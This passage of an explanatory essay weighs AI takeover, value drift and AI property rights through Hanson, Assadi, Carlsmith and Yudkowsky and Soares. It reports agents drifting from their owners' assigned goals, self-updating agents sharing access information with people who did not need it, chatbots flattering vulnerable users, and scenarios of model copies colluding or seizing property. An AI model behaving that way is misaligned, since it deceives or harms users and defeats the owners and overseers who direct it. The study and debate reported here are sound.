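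The rankings also don't measure how much computing power each developer has. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the leading developers, so a company with more computing power could get much more out of a model no better than its rivals'. On this evidence, no developer had a clear public lead by December 2026, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge whether one had a private lead.

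### When many AIs act together

Even an AI with a large lead would face opponents who had powerful AI of their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a widely read scenario where AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029 and a misaligned AI later kills everyone. Buterin argues that people with such technology would also have far better defences against engineered diseases, hacking and manipulation than they have today, so the attacker might not win. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and that the AI systems building those defences could leave out any that stood in their way.

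It is unclear what counts as "one AI" in Hanson's poll, because a developer can run one model as hundreds of thousands of copies, and copies or different models might work together. In 2026, a large group of AI agents did act together, in ways their developer had not intended. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes this as the event that made takeover seem a real possibility, although one person's reaction is poor evidence of how likely takeover is.

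Hanson's reassurance depends on there being enough powerful parties willing to restrain a rogue, so the useful test of whether a group is one AI is whether its members would restrain one another, not how many programs or computers it contains. Suppose one copy of a model tries to rob a bank while another copy guards the bank's computers. For this purpose, they count as two parties if the guard stops the thief, even though they are identical software with different instructions, and as parts of one system if the guard lets the thief in.

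By this test, copies that one developer runs on a single project are one AI. Counting them separately would rule out foom by definition, since the growth model assumes a workforce of copies. Copies that work for competing customers are harder to classify. They have the same training, so a hidden flaw in one is probably in all of them, and they might cooperate without negotiating. But they see different information and pursue different assignments. Drexler argues that a system of many agents is not equivalent to a single agent, and that collusion among AIs is fragile and easy to disrupt. His argument seems more plausible when the AIs come from different developers and have opposing jobs than when most of the world's guards and auditors are copies of one model.

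An alliance of different models from several developers could take over the world without foom as Hanson defines it, because no small project would have outrun the others and the intelligence explosion might have been entirely global. The outcome would be about as bad for the victims, but different evidence is relevant. A close race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google makes it less likely that one company's AI will overpower everyone else. It offers much less protection against an alliance, because every leading model could be a member.

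## What value drift means and what causes it

Competition may stop one AI from overpowering the rest, but it can also change which values guide the world. This is one route to Hanson's second answer, value drift, a term that writers use for three different things:

- Change in a society's values across generations. Most people in rich countries have fewer children and less religion than their great-grandparents had, and many see nothing wrong with that.
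- Goal drift in a single AI system. An agent whose owner told it to maximise profit might, after reading hundreds of messages about climate change, start buying shares in low-emission companies instead.
- Selection among many agents, which favours whichever values spread best. If some investors reinvest every dollar and others spend part of their income on music, the first group will eventually own nearly everything, even if nobody changes their mind.

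Hanson's poll option covers the first of these. Selection can cause it, as can teaching, propaganda and fashion. Goal drift matters for his question only when it affects enough of society. One trading agent that drifts costs its owner money, but millions of AI tutors that drifted in the same direction could change what the next generation believes.

### The selection argument

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, but nobody could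 choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

The argument has three premises:

1. Agents (people, firms, states or AI systems) differ in their values.
2. Some values make the agents that hold them grow faster, for example by leading them to save more or make more copies of themselves.
3. Nobody can stop the competition.

If agents also pass their values on to their successors, and the competition lasts long enough, the fastest-growing values end up dominating.

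Hanson (1998) made an early version of this argument about space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He reasoned that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes such a frontier, where colonists reach a star, build up an economy there and launch "seeds" towards further stars. Those who stop to build mansions or sculptures fall behind, so after hundreds of thousands of years everyone at the front follows nearly the fastest strategy possible. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, and offered the analysis as a baseline for comparing other scenarios.

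Assadi's other main example is digital minds, or minds that run on computers. Employers could easily copy and modify these minds, so the minds might quickly evolve towards greater focus, more commitment to work or more fear of doing badly. In the most extreme case, which Assadi credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds might stop being conscious altogether if consciousness did not help them compete.

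The second premise is easier to dispute than the first. A patient agent that wants a universe full of art has good reason to grow as fast as its rivals now and make the art later, once it is safe. If every agent did this, they would all grow at the same rate despite their different values. Assadi traces this reply to the researcher Carl Shulman and to Christiano. It works only if a safe time eventually comes and the agents' goals can wait until then. Someone who wants a pleasant life this year, for example, has to spend resources on it now.

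Even if all three premises hold, they imply a future that nobody chose, and that future may not be bad. Evolution and competition produced much of what people value today. Assadi argues that spreading well and being good are different properties, and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. Supporting Hanson's option would also require showing that the mismatch is large.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

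Suppose agents that keep present values own 99% of the world's resources and rivals own the other 1%. Both groups' wealth compounds continuously, but the rivals' annual growth rate is higher by s. The ratio of the first group's wealth to the rivals' starts at 99 and shrinks by a factor of e^(st) over t years. The two groups have equal wealth when e^(st) = 99, which takes ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s. After the same time again, the rivals own 99%.

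| Rivals' extra growth per year | Years until present values hold half | Years until they hold 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 2% | 230 | 460 |
| 10% | 46 | 92 |
| 50% | 9 | 18 |

The 2% row could describe two groups that earn the same return on their investments, where one spends 2% of its wealth each year on things it enjoys and the other reinvests everything. An advantage of 50% a year is hard to imagine in today's economy, but Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, considers an economy of digital minds that doubles every few months. If it doubled every four months, a group that grew about a quarter faster than the others would gain 50% a year on them.

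Rivals' small starting share does little to protect a slower-growing group. With a growth advantage of 2% a year, rivals that start with 0.01% of resources need 460 years to reach half, only twice as long as rivals that start with 1%. The slower group can still get richer as its share shrinks. If its wealth grows by 2% a year, it will be 99 times as rich by the time rivals that started with 1% reach half, although a smaller share may bring less influence.

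The weakest assumption in the example is that s stays the same for centuries. The slower group could notice and save more, or vote to tax the faster one. Assadi acknowledges that many practices survive today even though they seem to be competitive disadvantages. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Assadi suggests two reasons why competition seems weak now. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they have room for choice, and technology changes too fast for any one set of practices to take over before conditions change again. Both conditions could end if growth reaches physical limits and technology stops improving.

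### Three ways out

According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but people do not want. None has ever existed. One might arise by agreement, through a new religion or ideology, or by conquest if one country's growth sped up well before everyone else's. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to 95%. The same gain relative to the rest of the world would take it only to about 75%, though that might still be enough for conquest.

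States or other groups could also coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Global coordination is harder because rivals hide information and cannot easily commit to keeping promises. Assadi considers whether technology could help, such as robots that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty.

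A 2015 programming contest illustrates the difficulty. Contestants had to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked correct to expert readers but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

If defence had a strong advantage, groups would not need to coordinate, because a group that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. It is unclear whether defence will have the advantage before then.

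If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With made-up values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the lower bound is 21%. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 10% chance that it does not, the bound falls to about 19%.

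Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. However, they need to be very confident only in the overall conclusion, not in each step. A person who thinks each way out is 79% likely, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound below 1%. The bound also depends on the claim that competition always leads to an outcome nobody chose when the three conditions fail, and a society of patient agents might be an exception.

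### Drift from too little selection

More recently, Hanson has become worried about a kind of drift with almost the opposite cause. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that human success depends on cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's behaviour and cultures whose habits work well outlast others. This process needs many different cultures, strong selection between them, and slow enough change in both the environment and the cultures themselves. He thinks all four conditions have worsened since 1700.

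| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A hundred or two national cultures, with one shared culture among the world's elites |
| Selection | War, famine and disease wiped out cultures that went wrong | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change in the environment | World population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
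| Change from within | Each generation mostly tried to live like the last | Societies admire activists who change their norms |

Technology and business practices are exceptions, because individuals and firms can vary them and others can copy whatever works. Hanson worries about norms that a whole culture has to share. Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* compares these norms to company rules. An employee usually can't ignore the company's rules for documenting work, so better rules spread mainly when companies that have them beat companies that don't. If there were only one company, nothing would correct a bad rule.

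None of this requires AI. Hanson thinks drift already explains falling fertility and may also contribute to mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation. He projects that world population will peak and decline, that innovation will then nearly stop, and that small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will dominate within a few centuries. He calls a culture "maladaptive" if it tends to shrink or disappear, even if its members like their values, whereas his poll asked about bad values. Anyone who wants the present culture to last has reason to consider maladaptive values bad.

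*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that accompanied the interview, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts the forecast of collapse. It argues that innovation has been so uneven through history that population is unlikely to be its main driver. It quotes Boyd and Richerson, two scholars of cultural evolution, who think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. But Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that its results "are not a forecast".

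Hanson worries in his selection argument that competition will remove whatever people value but don't need, and in his cultural argument that norms will drift until they stop working if there is no competition. A world government could therefore solve the first problem and make the second one worse. Digital minds might solve the second and worsen the first. Since owners could copy them cheaply, Hanson expects their wages to fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevents it, and wages that low would restore strong selection between their cultures.

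### Goal drift in AI systems

Researchers can measure goal drift more directly than cultural change, because they know which goal they gave the system. In *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in a simulated stock market over runs of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and when messages pressed them to pursue a different goal.

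Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to reduce emissions instead. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and, for a fully invested fund, equals the share of money in stocks that don't serve its assigned goal. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, stayed at or close to zero.

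The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps and then gave another model its portfolio and message history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal over the next ten steps. In a variant where the goal itself changed partway through, most models spent new money correctly but failed to sell the wrong stocks they had inherited.

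This matters wherever one agent continues another's work, since a weak system could pass its drift to a stronger one. But some of the measured drift may just reflect unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled until the researchers told it explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

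An agent can also change by keeping notes or rewriting its own procedures. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant and compared agents that could update themselves with otherwise identical agents that could not. The self-updating agents completed more tasks in every comparison except one, but they also failed safety tests that the fixed agents passed. In one example, an agent turned feedback on an earlier task into a general rule and later shared access information with someone who did not need it.

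Das and colleagues searched for such failures, revising the tasks to find cases where only the self-updating agent went wrong, so their results prove that the problem exists but don't measure how often it normally occurs. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found something similar with stored memories. The models it tested never behaved unsafely without memory, but some did once they had it, and in a customer service scenario the change could be abrupt.

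### Values that change in training

The tests above changed only a model's instructions, history or notes, whereas training changes the model itself. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through two common stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed their values early and quickly. Preference optimisation, the next stage, in which a model learns which answers people prefer, then changed them very little.

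In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the training data. They collected survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, including 200 that divided Democrats and Republicans. They used these questions to make eleven training sets, in which the share of answers matching one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three models with five combinations of methods.

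When the models answered directly, they exaggerated any imbalance in their training data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time on its training questions. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but not the underlying preference. A second round of imitation training with balanced data could remove a preference, while one common form of preference optimisation left most of it in place. Smaller models trained on these models' outputs also picked up their preferences, even when the training material contained no opinion questions.

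The selection argument requires values to pass from one generation to the next, and that last result shows that this can happen between AI models without anyone intending it. But Liu and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions, from models far smaller than the leading ones, and a model's survey answers may be weak evidence of how it would run a company.

### From single agents to whole societies

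In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned values from a large international survey to about 1,200 AI agents simulating people, and had them discuss topics such as retirement and farming. After each conversation, an agent stored a summary that could influence its next one. Over about 4,000 conversations, only 2 to 7% of the agents drifted from their assigned values, but more than half had failed to express those values from the start. Moderate profiles tended to turn into traditional ones, and some rare combinations became much more common. The models' built-in tendencies seem to have shaped the agents more than persuasion did.

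The choice of model can also affect how a simulated society is governed. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that one such society, Emergence World, went from stable government to total collapse when only the model behind the agents changed. This is a reason to worry about a real society that relies on a few models, but it is weak evidence about how one would behave, because the simulation had no human citizens, courts or history.

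None of these experiments tests the central claim of the selection argument, that some values spread because the agents holding them grow faster. Nor do they follow a culture across human generations. Preventing drift in individual agents would not make society stable. If every agent kept its goals and copied them perfectly into its successors, selection would work more reliably, because successful values would not get lost. Society could also stay much the same while many individual agents drifted, if their errors cancelled out or their owners kept correcting them.

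### Lock-in

Preventing all drift would create the opposite danger, lock-in, where some values or institutions become so entrenched that later change is nearly impossible. Lock-in has always been hard for human societies because leaders die and their successors disagree. Assadi explains how AI that can do almost all human work could remove these obstacles. Computers can store complex values and correct copying errors, and software does not have to age. If a system's goals drifted anyway, its operators could reset it to an earlier version. A group that chose the goals of such systems and put the systems in charge of enforcing the law could keep a society's values unchanged for an extremely long time.

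To stop drift completely, someone would have to prevent every person, state and AI from adopting new values and passing them on, and make sure that the enforcers' own values never changed either. No one could then correct a mistake in the original values. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to do this, slavery might still be legal in most of the world.

The danger would be worst under a single world government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its leaders would have no outside world to compare themselves with or rivals to fall behind, so they could stay in power by avoiding all change. If their control were imperfect, Hanson's cultural drift could occur instead, with no competing culture to replace the one that had gone wrong.

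Some changes in values may be improvements. Assadi considers whether people might come to agree on moral questions as they learn more, either because there are moral facts to discover or because careful reflection leads different people to similar answers. Preserving today's values would prevent that. A more limited aim would be to block the changes that competition forces on people and allow those they would accept after reflection. These two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in practice, since people whose values have already changed usually approve of the result.

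## Whether change through AI is worse than change through descendants

Hanson asks why a change in values should be worse when it comes through machines instead of children. In 2017, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* already treated both as successors, who might be "biological, robotic or something else". Hanson has since argued more generally that AIs are descendants of a kind, so fear of what they will value is mostly fear of the future.

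Hanson states this argument most precisely in *AI is Acceleration* (2026). He argues that descendants have always gained ability relative to their living ancestors, until they could win most conflicts between them. Descendants have also changed their values and priorities against their ancestors' wishes, yet their ancestors usually made great sacrifices for them. Hanson expects the same of AIs, which "will literally be descended from us". Preventing such changes in AIs would require powers over descendants that no generation has had.

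In his view, AI mainly makes such changes happen sooner. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that culture can make people very different from one another, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that technology and the economy will change more than 50 times as fast within the next century or so. At 50 times today's pace, six years would bring as much change as 300 years, or roughly ten generations, do now. People alive today would then share the world with more powerful descendants who had very different values, even if all those descendants were human.

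Hanson counts AIs as descendants by defining a person's "genes" broadly in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), as whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behaviour. He argues that most of these have been in culture instead of DNA for at least ten thousand years. He also argues that developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a liking for law, which the AIs will pass on to the AIs they help build. Hanson compares opposition to AI with a ban on leaving Earth, justified by the fear that people in space might one day dominate those at home. Nobody lives in space yet, so the ban would only hold back the descendants of people on Earth.

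On this definition a teacher's pupils are descendants too, so calling AIs descendants does little to show whether change through them is worse. How much an AI inherits matters more. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson expects it to inherit a lot, because the organisations that make AIs and the customers who use them "roughly" choose the AIs' values. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong linkpost called this claim the critical crux, and thought that current technology comes nowhere close to letting people choose an AI's values.

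### Why training may not settle what an AI wants

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against Hanson's claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains their reasoning with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter could plan its food stores, but this would take a sophisticated brain. An urge to hide nuts was far easier to evolve. Squirrels with the urge survived more winters, so squirrels today hide nuts because they want to, without knowing what the nuts are for.

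Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from gradient descent, which trains modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers to improve its score. It strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour, which may not be the goal the developers wanted. The model ends up with proxies, which are drives that lead to the intended behaviour under training conditions.

Proxies can fail when conditions change. A taste for sugar led early humans to nutritious food, but people later learned to make unhealthy food sweeter than anything their ancestors ate. A superintelligent AI would have many more options than a food company. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find things that satisfy its drives much better than happy humans would, and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those things.

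Training data can also fit more than one goal. If developers reward a model whenever users approve of its answers, "help the user" and "please the user" fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares think models have learned to please users, and point to chatbots that flattered users at risk of psychosis.

Flattery is good evidence that training can produce a proxy. But developers can see and reduce this fault, and children who get a lot of praise can learn it too. It falls well short of supporting the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training moved models' opinions in the direction of the data but too far, which suggests something in between. In The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a writer who agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say judged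 that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

The comparison with evolution is also open to dispute. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task resembles breeding animals more than natural selection, because breeders select for the traits they want. Most dogs are friendly because people did not let aggressive ones breed, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Breeding describes current training better than natural selection does, but it works only while the breeder can test the animals and remove the bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that behaves well while it is weak and that nobody can correct once it is strong.

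### Whether the argument proves too much

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied on the day the book came out. The book's argument seemed to him to "prove way too much". If selection or training tells us little about what a mind will later want, he reasoned, the same is true of any descendants that selection or training has changed. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", then on his reasoning the book's logic requires us to stop "them" from ever existing, because we cannot predict what they will want and they will be able to kill us. This would apply whether they are AIs, space colonists or our own great-grandchildren.

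Hanson also doubts three of the book's claims. The first is that happy minds are rare among possible minds. He thinks they are probably common. Neither side has much evidence, and Hanson himself wrote in *AI is Acceleration* that we have "almost no data" on which physical systems are conscious.

He also suspects that past training allows some prediction. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's reply, thought evolution's failures were predictable. A brain that detects sugar with a few simple checks will respond to anything that passes them, including artificial sweeteners. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, monasteries or the peacock's tail in this way. If both are right, developers can expect training to go wrong somewhere but often cannot predict where.

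Finally, Hanson doubts that all influence over an AI has to come early. People might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. Foom would leave no time for that, but if AI advanced more slowly, with several developers competing, people could have years. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about values is therefore much stronger if foom is likely.

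The objection that the argument proves too much holds only if human descendants can change as much as AIs can. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider culture minor relative to DNA, and this is probably where they disagree. A child raised in a very strange culture still has a human brain, with human hunger, pain and attachment, which limit what culture can change. A new AI model starts as random numbers. Someone can therefore believe that a trained AI could end up wanting almost anything without believing the same about their grandchildren.

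The charge is less damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they do not treat every unpredictable change in values as a total loss. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they call a civilisation locked into 21st-century values "outright dystopian", and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They would welcome many kinds of strange minds, but they think most possible minds would not welcome others in return. They also think an AI with absolute power would probably leave no room for anyone else and might not even be conscious.

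They are answering people who would accept replacement by AI. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be "so bad". Others want to plan for it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating an AI to be a "Worthy Successor".

### Carlsmith's case for more influence

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or marking it out as a group to distrust and dominate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the accusation in three steps:

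1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to kill, overthrow governments and take property, and likelier to have values that make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own kind.

Hanson supports the second step by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope. Carlsmith finds the first claim under-argued, because a system can learn to do a human job without acquiring human values. He finds the second more interesting and accepts it for the sake of argument. If human values would drift even without AI until the future was worthless by our standards, someone who cares about the future would have reason to want more influence over it. They would have no reason to worry less about AIs just because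 our grandchildren are equally dangerous.

Hanson often appeals to the past, arguing that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us, so perhaps we should leave our own descendants alone. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad that their own values won. Even creatures that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad about this after thinking it over. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

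Hanson cannot easily use that defence, because he thinks arguments have done little to change values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Hanson listed changes that people of the past would dislike, including the loss of their gods, less respect for elders and more promiscuity. Mowshowitz replied that most of those people would accept modern values on reflection. If Hanson is right, the Greeks had good reason by their own standards to prevent the modern world, even though we are glad they did not.

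More influence does not have to mean lock-in, and Carlsmith would leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection. He also does not accept that shaping future people is the same as brainwashing them. If a boulder is about to press a button that will create one person, and you divert it to a button that will create another, you have not altered anyone's mind. He admits that AI training is a harder case, because it does not look like creating a mind from scratch.

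Hanson's remaining objection is to what limiting drift would involve. In Lantz's paraphrase, he tells the AI researcher Katja Grace that reducing the risk of drift seems neither feasible nor fair. Controlling change worldwide would take some form of global government, and he fears a civilisation that never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. Carlsmith's argument does not establish how much we should give up for influence over the future. But influence comes in degrees, and parents can choose their children's school even if they cannot control their great-grandchildren.

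### Five differences between AIs and children

**Speed** is a sound reason to consider change through AI worse, though fast change is not unique to AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually leads somewhere very strange. Hanson replies that he sees no reason to measure the rate of change by clock years instead of by the events that the main participants experience. His measure may be fair to AIs that live through a century of events in a year, but humans would still need years to hold an election or raise a child, so they would have fewer chances to respond.

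Our descendants will also share our biology for the next few generations. Hanson points out that people have differed enormously over religion, family and work. But people in all the cultures he has in mind felt love, envy, shame and fear. He expects AIs to keep versions of love and laughter because these serve a purpose, but that purpose may depend on the body. For example, love for infants is useful to humans because human babies are helpless, but software that copies itself has no infants to care for. The difference between descendants and AIs will shrink if people redesign their own genes or run copies of their brains on computers.

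Biology could also be a moral reason to favour humans for their own sake. Hanson argues that evolution does not support such favouritism when the alternative is one's own descendants. Aaronson replied that we cannot learn from evolution whom we should favour. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him at least that people have no obligation to live for spreading their genes, even though evolution shaped them to do so.

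Hanson's best evidence that AIs resemble children is that they learn from human culture. Modern models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and another commenter on the LessWrong linkpost thought GPT-4 much better aligned than the raw model before its final training. Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* because people made it care. Grace replied that it can briefly pretend to care. A model can understand human values without sharing them, as a swindler can understand a victim's. The resemblance is real in current behaviour, but nobody has tested whether it would last in a far more powerful system, and Hanson himself expects AIs to become very strange eventually.

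The clearest differences between AIs and descendants are that developers can inspect and copy AIs. They can test an AI in thousands of invented situations and restore an earlier version if it fails, which no parent can do with a child. But copies of a model share its faults. If each of a million children has an independent 1% chance of growing up dangerous, about 10,000 will, and the other 990,000 can restrain them. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and runs as a million copies, there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of dangerous individuals is the same, but only the second case could leave nobody to restrain them.

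Whether people alive today will overlap with successors whose values are very different depends mostly on how fast values change. Our descendants ten generations from now will never meet us, so they cannot harm us however strange their values are. AIs that changed as much within a decade would live alongside us. Hanson accepts this, but says that fast-changing human descendants would also overlap with their ancestors, and asks how sure anyone is that those descendants would be less likely than AIs to kill them. The shared biology of parents and children is some reason to expect more restraint, though history has plenty of exceptions. Whether AIs would obey laws that protect humans is a separate question from whether they would share human values.

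### Ten generations or ten years

The world could come to be guided by the same new values in two ways. Ten generations of humans could arrive at them over 300 years, or AI systems could arrive at them in ten years and run the world from then on.

Whether two futures are "equally far" depends on what a person values. Hanson asked Grace whether it would matter if a song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as they still liked music. He sees no principled place to stop moving to broader categories. The same two futures may be a complete loss to someone who cares about hip hop itself and no loss to someone who cares only about creative skill.

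If only the final values matter, the two futures are equally good or bad. Anyone who fears the second must then fear the first as much, as Hanson says. The following moral assumptions can separate them:

- **People alive now have a special claim.** Everyone alive at the start of the first future dies before it arrives. At today's death rates, more than nine in ten would live to see the second, and any harm it did would fall on them.
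- **Later losses count for less.** If a loss counts for 1% less with each year of delay, one that is 300 years away has about 5% of its full weight and one that is ten years away has about 90%. Discounting by the amount of change instead of by years, as Hanson's view of clock time suggests, removes the gap.
- **Experience matters as well as values.** Two societies can pursue the same goals although only one of them feels anything. Grace objected to a future in which an unconscious process just makes a number go up. Hanson thought developers could add experience cheaply if customers wanted it, but she suspected that customers might prefer workers without it.
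- **Human descent matters in itself.** This makes the first future better even if the AIs are happy and conscious.
- **The way values change matters.** Someone who wants people to accept each change freely may prefer 300 years of argument and child-rearing. The preference is weaker if humans drift without reflecting and AIs reflect a great deal in their ten years.

The example also assumes that the ending is fixed in advance, which is never true of a real choice. Suppose people have a 10% chance in any 30 years of noticing that values are going wrong and reversing the change. They would then avoid the first, slower future about 65% of the time and the second, faster one less than 4% of the time. Someone who valued the two endings equally would still have reason to prefer the slower path, unless AI also made people about 30 times faster at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

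## Whether AIs able to take human property would take it

People who can no longer earn wages could live on their savings in an economy run by AIs, but only if the AIs do not take those savings. Hanson thought there was a good chance that they would not. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. He thought they would want people they liked, cheap goods and protection from theft, and would care little how the locals had answered a survey about values. He recommended choosing robots the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best ones are skilled and law-abiding, because they make good trading partners. Once they are vastly more capable, humans are like retirees, who have little to sell and mostly need their neighbours to respect property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that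 protects humans, Hanson expected people's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

The LessWrong reply *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objected that an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better than one that only traded with them. That is true, but law matters most if nobody manages to build the first kind.

Wei Dai disagreed with Hanson more directly, claiming that property rights would probably not survive a large gap in ability. He gave no mechanism, but one is easy to suggest. A retiree abroad relies on the police and the courts, and in Hanson's later era these might be AIs. Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a similar worry, that a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the person might produce with it. Grace came to doubt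 this reasoning because it assumes one AI dealing with one person, when there may be many of each.

### Why the strong usually leave the weak their property

According to Grace, when no single agent is stronger than all the others together, law is a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then faces two obstacles that don't depend on human kindness. They have to recruit a majority, and each person they approach might report them. Even people who would share the loot also have a reason to refuse, because one successful robbery makes the next easier to organise, and they may be among its victims.

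Assadi builds a full argument on the fear of being next in *The case for AI property rights*. It applies to a world where AIs own property too, and it makes three claims:

- Expropriating humans (taking their property without consent or fair payment) would frighten other owners.
- AI owners would share this fear, because any AI may one day be as obsolete as humans are.
- AIs would not find it easier to agree on some other rule that left humans out.

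In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan questioned Assadi about each step. Assadi said that property has two main functions. It settles who uses what, so a homeowner does not have to look for an empty house every night. It also rewards effort and investment, so a restaurant owner who keeps the profits has a reason to clean the floors.

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding the federal government's share. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans but mainly for economic reasons. If Americans saw a whole state lose everything, they would wonder who would be next and would work and invest less.

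The example does not show whether people hold back out of fear or affection. Filan also pointed out that Alaskans could fight back, and that they are in much the same position as other Americans, while a human who produces nothing is not in the same position as an AI that does all the work. Grace raises the same difficulty about left-handed people and the elderly, who may be protected as much by empathy as by law. She suggests looking instead at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression, though she had not studied the question extensively, was that societies treat them badly, sometimes terribly, but usually better than they would without law.

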